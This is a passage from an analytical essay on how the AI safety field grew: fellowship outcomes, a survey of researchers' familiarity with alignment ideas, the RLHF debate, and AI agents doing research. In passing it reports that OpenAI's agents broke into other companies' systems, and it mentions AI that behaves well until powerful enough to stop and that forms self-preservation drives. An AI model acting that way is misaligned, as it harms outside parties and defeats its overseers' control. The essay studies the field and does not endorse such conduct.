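None of these figures shows what the fellows would have done otherwise. People who apply to MATS are already interested in safety and might have entered the field another way. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months (*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*). This effect is useful but modest, and it is the alumni's own estimate. A better test would follow applicants who narrowly missed a place and compare them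 with those who narrowly got one. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so there are plenty of near misses.

A student who looked up 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, also estimated that about 80% had stayed in AI safety. He used AI tools and quick personal judgements, and called the result directional. Only 12% had done another such fellowship first, which suggests that the programmes bring in new people. He also estimated that about 4.5% worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. If that is roughly right, few fellows go straight into capabilities research, and this step of the argument for publicity holds up fairly well for people who complete a fellowship.

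The field may not be able to use everyone who trains to join it. An April 2026 review of hiring projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships that year, about twice as many as worked in the whole field by the 2025 count. Organisations were mainly short of research supervisors, managers, experienced policy staff and grantmakers. Coefficient said a lack of staff time was the main limit on what it could achieve.

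### What AI researchers know of the argument

A much larger group never joins the field but builds the systems its researchers worry about. Rob Bensinger of MIRI described this group in *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML*, written in 2022 before ChatGPT. He thought many machine-learning researchers had never heard the case for danger in any detail, and that a lot of very clever people were still discussing AGI at roughly the level of 1995. He wanted those who knew the arguments to spread them, start conversations, and stop assuming everybody had heard the basics.

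People who discussed the essay suggested other reasons for the silence. One said AGI wasn't a respectable subject, and compared it to nuclear fusion, a field with a long history of overpromising. Another thought AI researchers were very good at solving ethical problems such as fairness once they took them on, but that the people around them largely determined which problems they chose. If so, better explanations alone would not have changed much.

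Bensinger was giving his impression, and nobody had surveyed what researchers knew. Three years later, Field (2025) surveyed them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He e-mailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a major machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey.

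Field asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from the safety literature. The table gives the share who knew each idea well or fairly well, and the share who had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

| Idea | Knew it well or fairly well | Knew the name at most |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% | 63% |
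| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% | 77% |

Scalable oversight means supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Instrumental convergence is the claim that machines with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. It is one of the main steps in the argument that advanced AI is dangerous, but most of these experts hardly knew the term. They may still have known the idea by another name, since 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

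Although 77% of them agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% thought people generally overstated those risks, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Many evidently thought it was sensible for researchers to be concerned, but didn't think they had to do anything yet. Like the open letter of 2015, the statement about concern was mild enough to attract people who disagreed about much else.

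Field found that people who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. He suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But the link is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other (0.23 × 0.23). Worry could also lead to familiarity, since people who are worried about AI have a reason to read about it. The safety researchers in the sample, who are both worried and well read, would produce some correlation by themselves.

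He also ran a small experiment in which each participant read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings by Russell, Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Participants became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result suggests that reading a few pages isn't enough to make up for unfamiliarity.

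### Whether the argument or the technology persuaded people

One explanation for this growth is that two decades of argument persuaded people. The rival explanation is that many researchers had known the argument for years but took it seriously only when they saw what the systems could do.

The dates of the conference papers fit the rival explanation better. In 2021, seven years after Bostrom's bestseller, safety papers were only 0.7% of the total. Their share quadrupled between 2022 and 2024, just after ChatGPT appeared. Hinton had discussed the dangers of AI with Bostrom years before he left Google in 2023, when he told The New York Times that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Even Coefficient, which had accepted the argument for a decade, attributes its new urgency largely to rapid progress in AI, including programs that write software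 by themselves and AI companies' growing revenue.

But people who became interested needed somewhere to work on the problem. Technical safety organisations had begun to multiply around 2020. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, started in 2021, and MATS ran its first programme in the winter of 2021–22. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, told Smith that organisations like Redwood clearly would not exist without philanthropy. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the incident. Redwood was there to help because its donors and founders had acted on the argument about AI risk when there was much less evidence for it.

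The conference papers also suggest how much of the growth came from the organised movement. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 whose full text was available had one. Papers with such a connection therefore make up only about 15% of the increase. That is a minimum, because the researchers checked only a fixed list of organisations and parts of each paper, and people can learn the argument without being funded by a safety organisation. Some of the remaining growth may owe little to the movement or its argument. Companies that sell chatbots need to stop customers from tricking the chatbots into giving dangerous instructions, and they would pay for that research even if nobody had raised the risk of extinction.

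There may be no correct way to divide the credit between the argument and impressive systems. Suppose 1% of researchers would work on safety if they had met neither, 2% if they had met only the argument, 4% if they had met only the systems, and 15% if they had met both. Taking away the argument would lose 11 percentage points, and taking away the systems would lose 13. Those losses add up to 24 points, which is more than the original 15. The numbers are invented, but they fit a plausible case in which few people believe the argument until they see the systems, and people who see only the systems are impressed but don't know what to worry about.

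Researchers could still learn more by asking newcomers when they first heard the argument and when they changed their work, then checking the second date against their publications. If most of them had known the argument for years and then changed at about the same time, the systems probably prompted the change. If they usually changed within a year of hearing the argument, whenever that was, the argument deserves more of the credit.

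It would be better still to run an experiment in which a funder starts AI safety groups at universities chosen at random, then compares how many students enter the field from universities with and without a new group. Students everywhere could use ChatGPT from the same day, but only some universities had a group that taught the case for AI safety. The experiment would measure what the argument adds now that the systems exist, but not what would have happened if nobody had made it in 2001.

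### Whether the recruits strengthened AI companies

Training on human feedback is the main test case for the fear that safety researchers help build the technology. Christiano helped develop the method as alignment research, and it later contributed to ChatGPT's success. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts 25 preprints on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, by which time it was standard practice in the industry.

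Christiano defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback in January 2023, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that researchers would struggle with the harder parts of alignment, such as supervising a system whose answers people can't check, until somebody had made the simple version work. He also thought the method had done little to bring powerful AI closer, because companies could have made a useful chatbot by training it to imitate good answers, and would have found some other way to fix the obvious faults. In his view, if safety researchers had held back, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress might have been more sudden. He didn't defend all such research, and he warned against treating progress in human feedback as progress in alignment.

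Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, was among those who disagreed. He thought human feedback had contributed a good deal to ChatGPT's success, which had brought a lot of money and attention into AI. He and Christiano mainly disagreed about what would have happened without human feedback. If imitation would have produced an equally popular chatbot a few months later, the world lost a few months at most because of Christiano's research. If it would have produced a duller one that few people used, the loss was larger. The rise in the number of papers doesn't settle this, because both men would expect researchers to adopt a method that worked.

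Two months later Lightcone closed its Berkeley offices, where people working on AI safety had met and worked. Habryka said he was no longer confident that helping this community grow was good for the world. Some of its largest effects had been to give AI companies talented people and a good reputation, and he suspected that many people who were supposedly doing alignment research were mostly making AI look respectable. This objection is broader than the one about human feedback because it applies even to researchers whose work never improves a product.

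Lazzaro (2024) reported that distrust of OpenAI over safety might be helping rivals such as Anthropic to attract AI researchers. If so, a company's concern for safety helps it compete for staff, including those who make its models more powerful. But safety researchers don't always stay at a company that benefits from their reputation. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left.

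The estimate that 4.5% of fellowship alumni work at leading companies outside the safety teams doesn't resolve Habryka's concern, which extended to people inside those teams. Resolving it would require knowing whether the companies would be weaker, or just more careless, without those people. Habryka went back to funding the field, and in July 2026 he announced Lightcone Commons, a system for distributing grants, with about $45 million expected to go out in its first round. Its evaluators include Yudkowsky and Soares, so he seems to have concluded that it matters a great deal who chooses the projects.

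### If AI agents do the research

AI agents could take over some of the research that publicity is meant to recruit people to do. Anthropic's models already write most of the company's code.

AI agents are best suited to problems with a measurable result. When a failure can be scored, an agent can try many methods and keep the best one, far faster than a person could. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues had turned vague worries into problems of this kind so that students could work on them, which also made them suitable for agents. But much of the 2013 quarrel was about dangers that can't be scored this way, such as a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop behaving well.

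For those, somebody has to judge which research is worth doing, and it would be hard even to test whether a model could do that. Suppose a model compared 50 pairs of research proposals and picked the one experts preferred in 30 of the pairs. A model that guessed would average 25, and would get 30 or more about one time in ten.

The experts' verdict would also be only an opinion. Nobody would know which proposals made AI safer until somebody had carried them out, and a model that disagreed with the experts could occasionally be right.

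If agents do take over the measurable problems, a funder who wants progress on one may soon do better to buy computing power than to train another graduate. Coefficient is already encouraging its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets. People who can choose good problems, and notice when a rising score doesn't reflect real progress, would become more valuable. The field was already short of them, and the review of hiring predicted that advances in AI would further reduce the need for junior staff. But researchers have usually developed that judgement by spending years on smaller problems, which agents would take over first.
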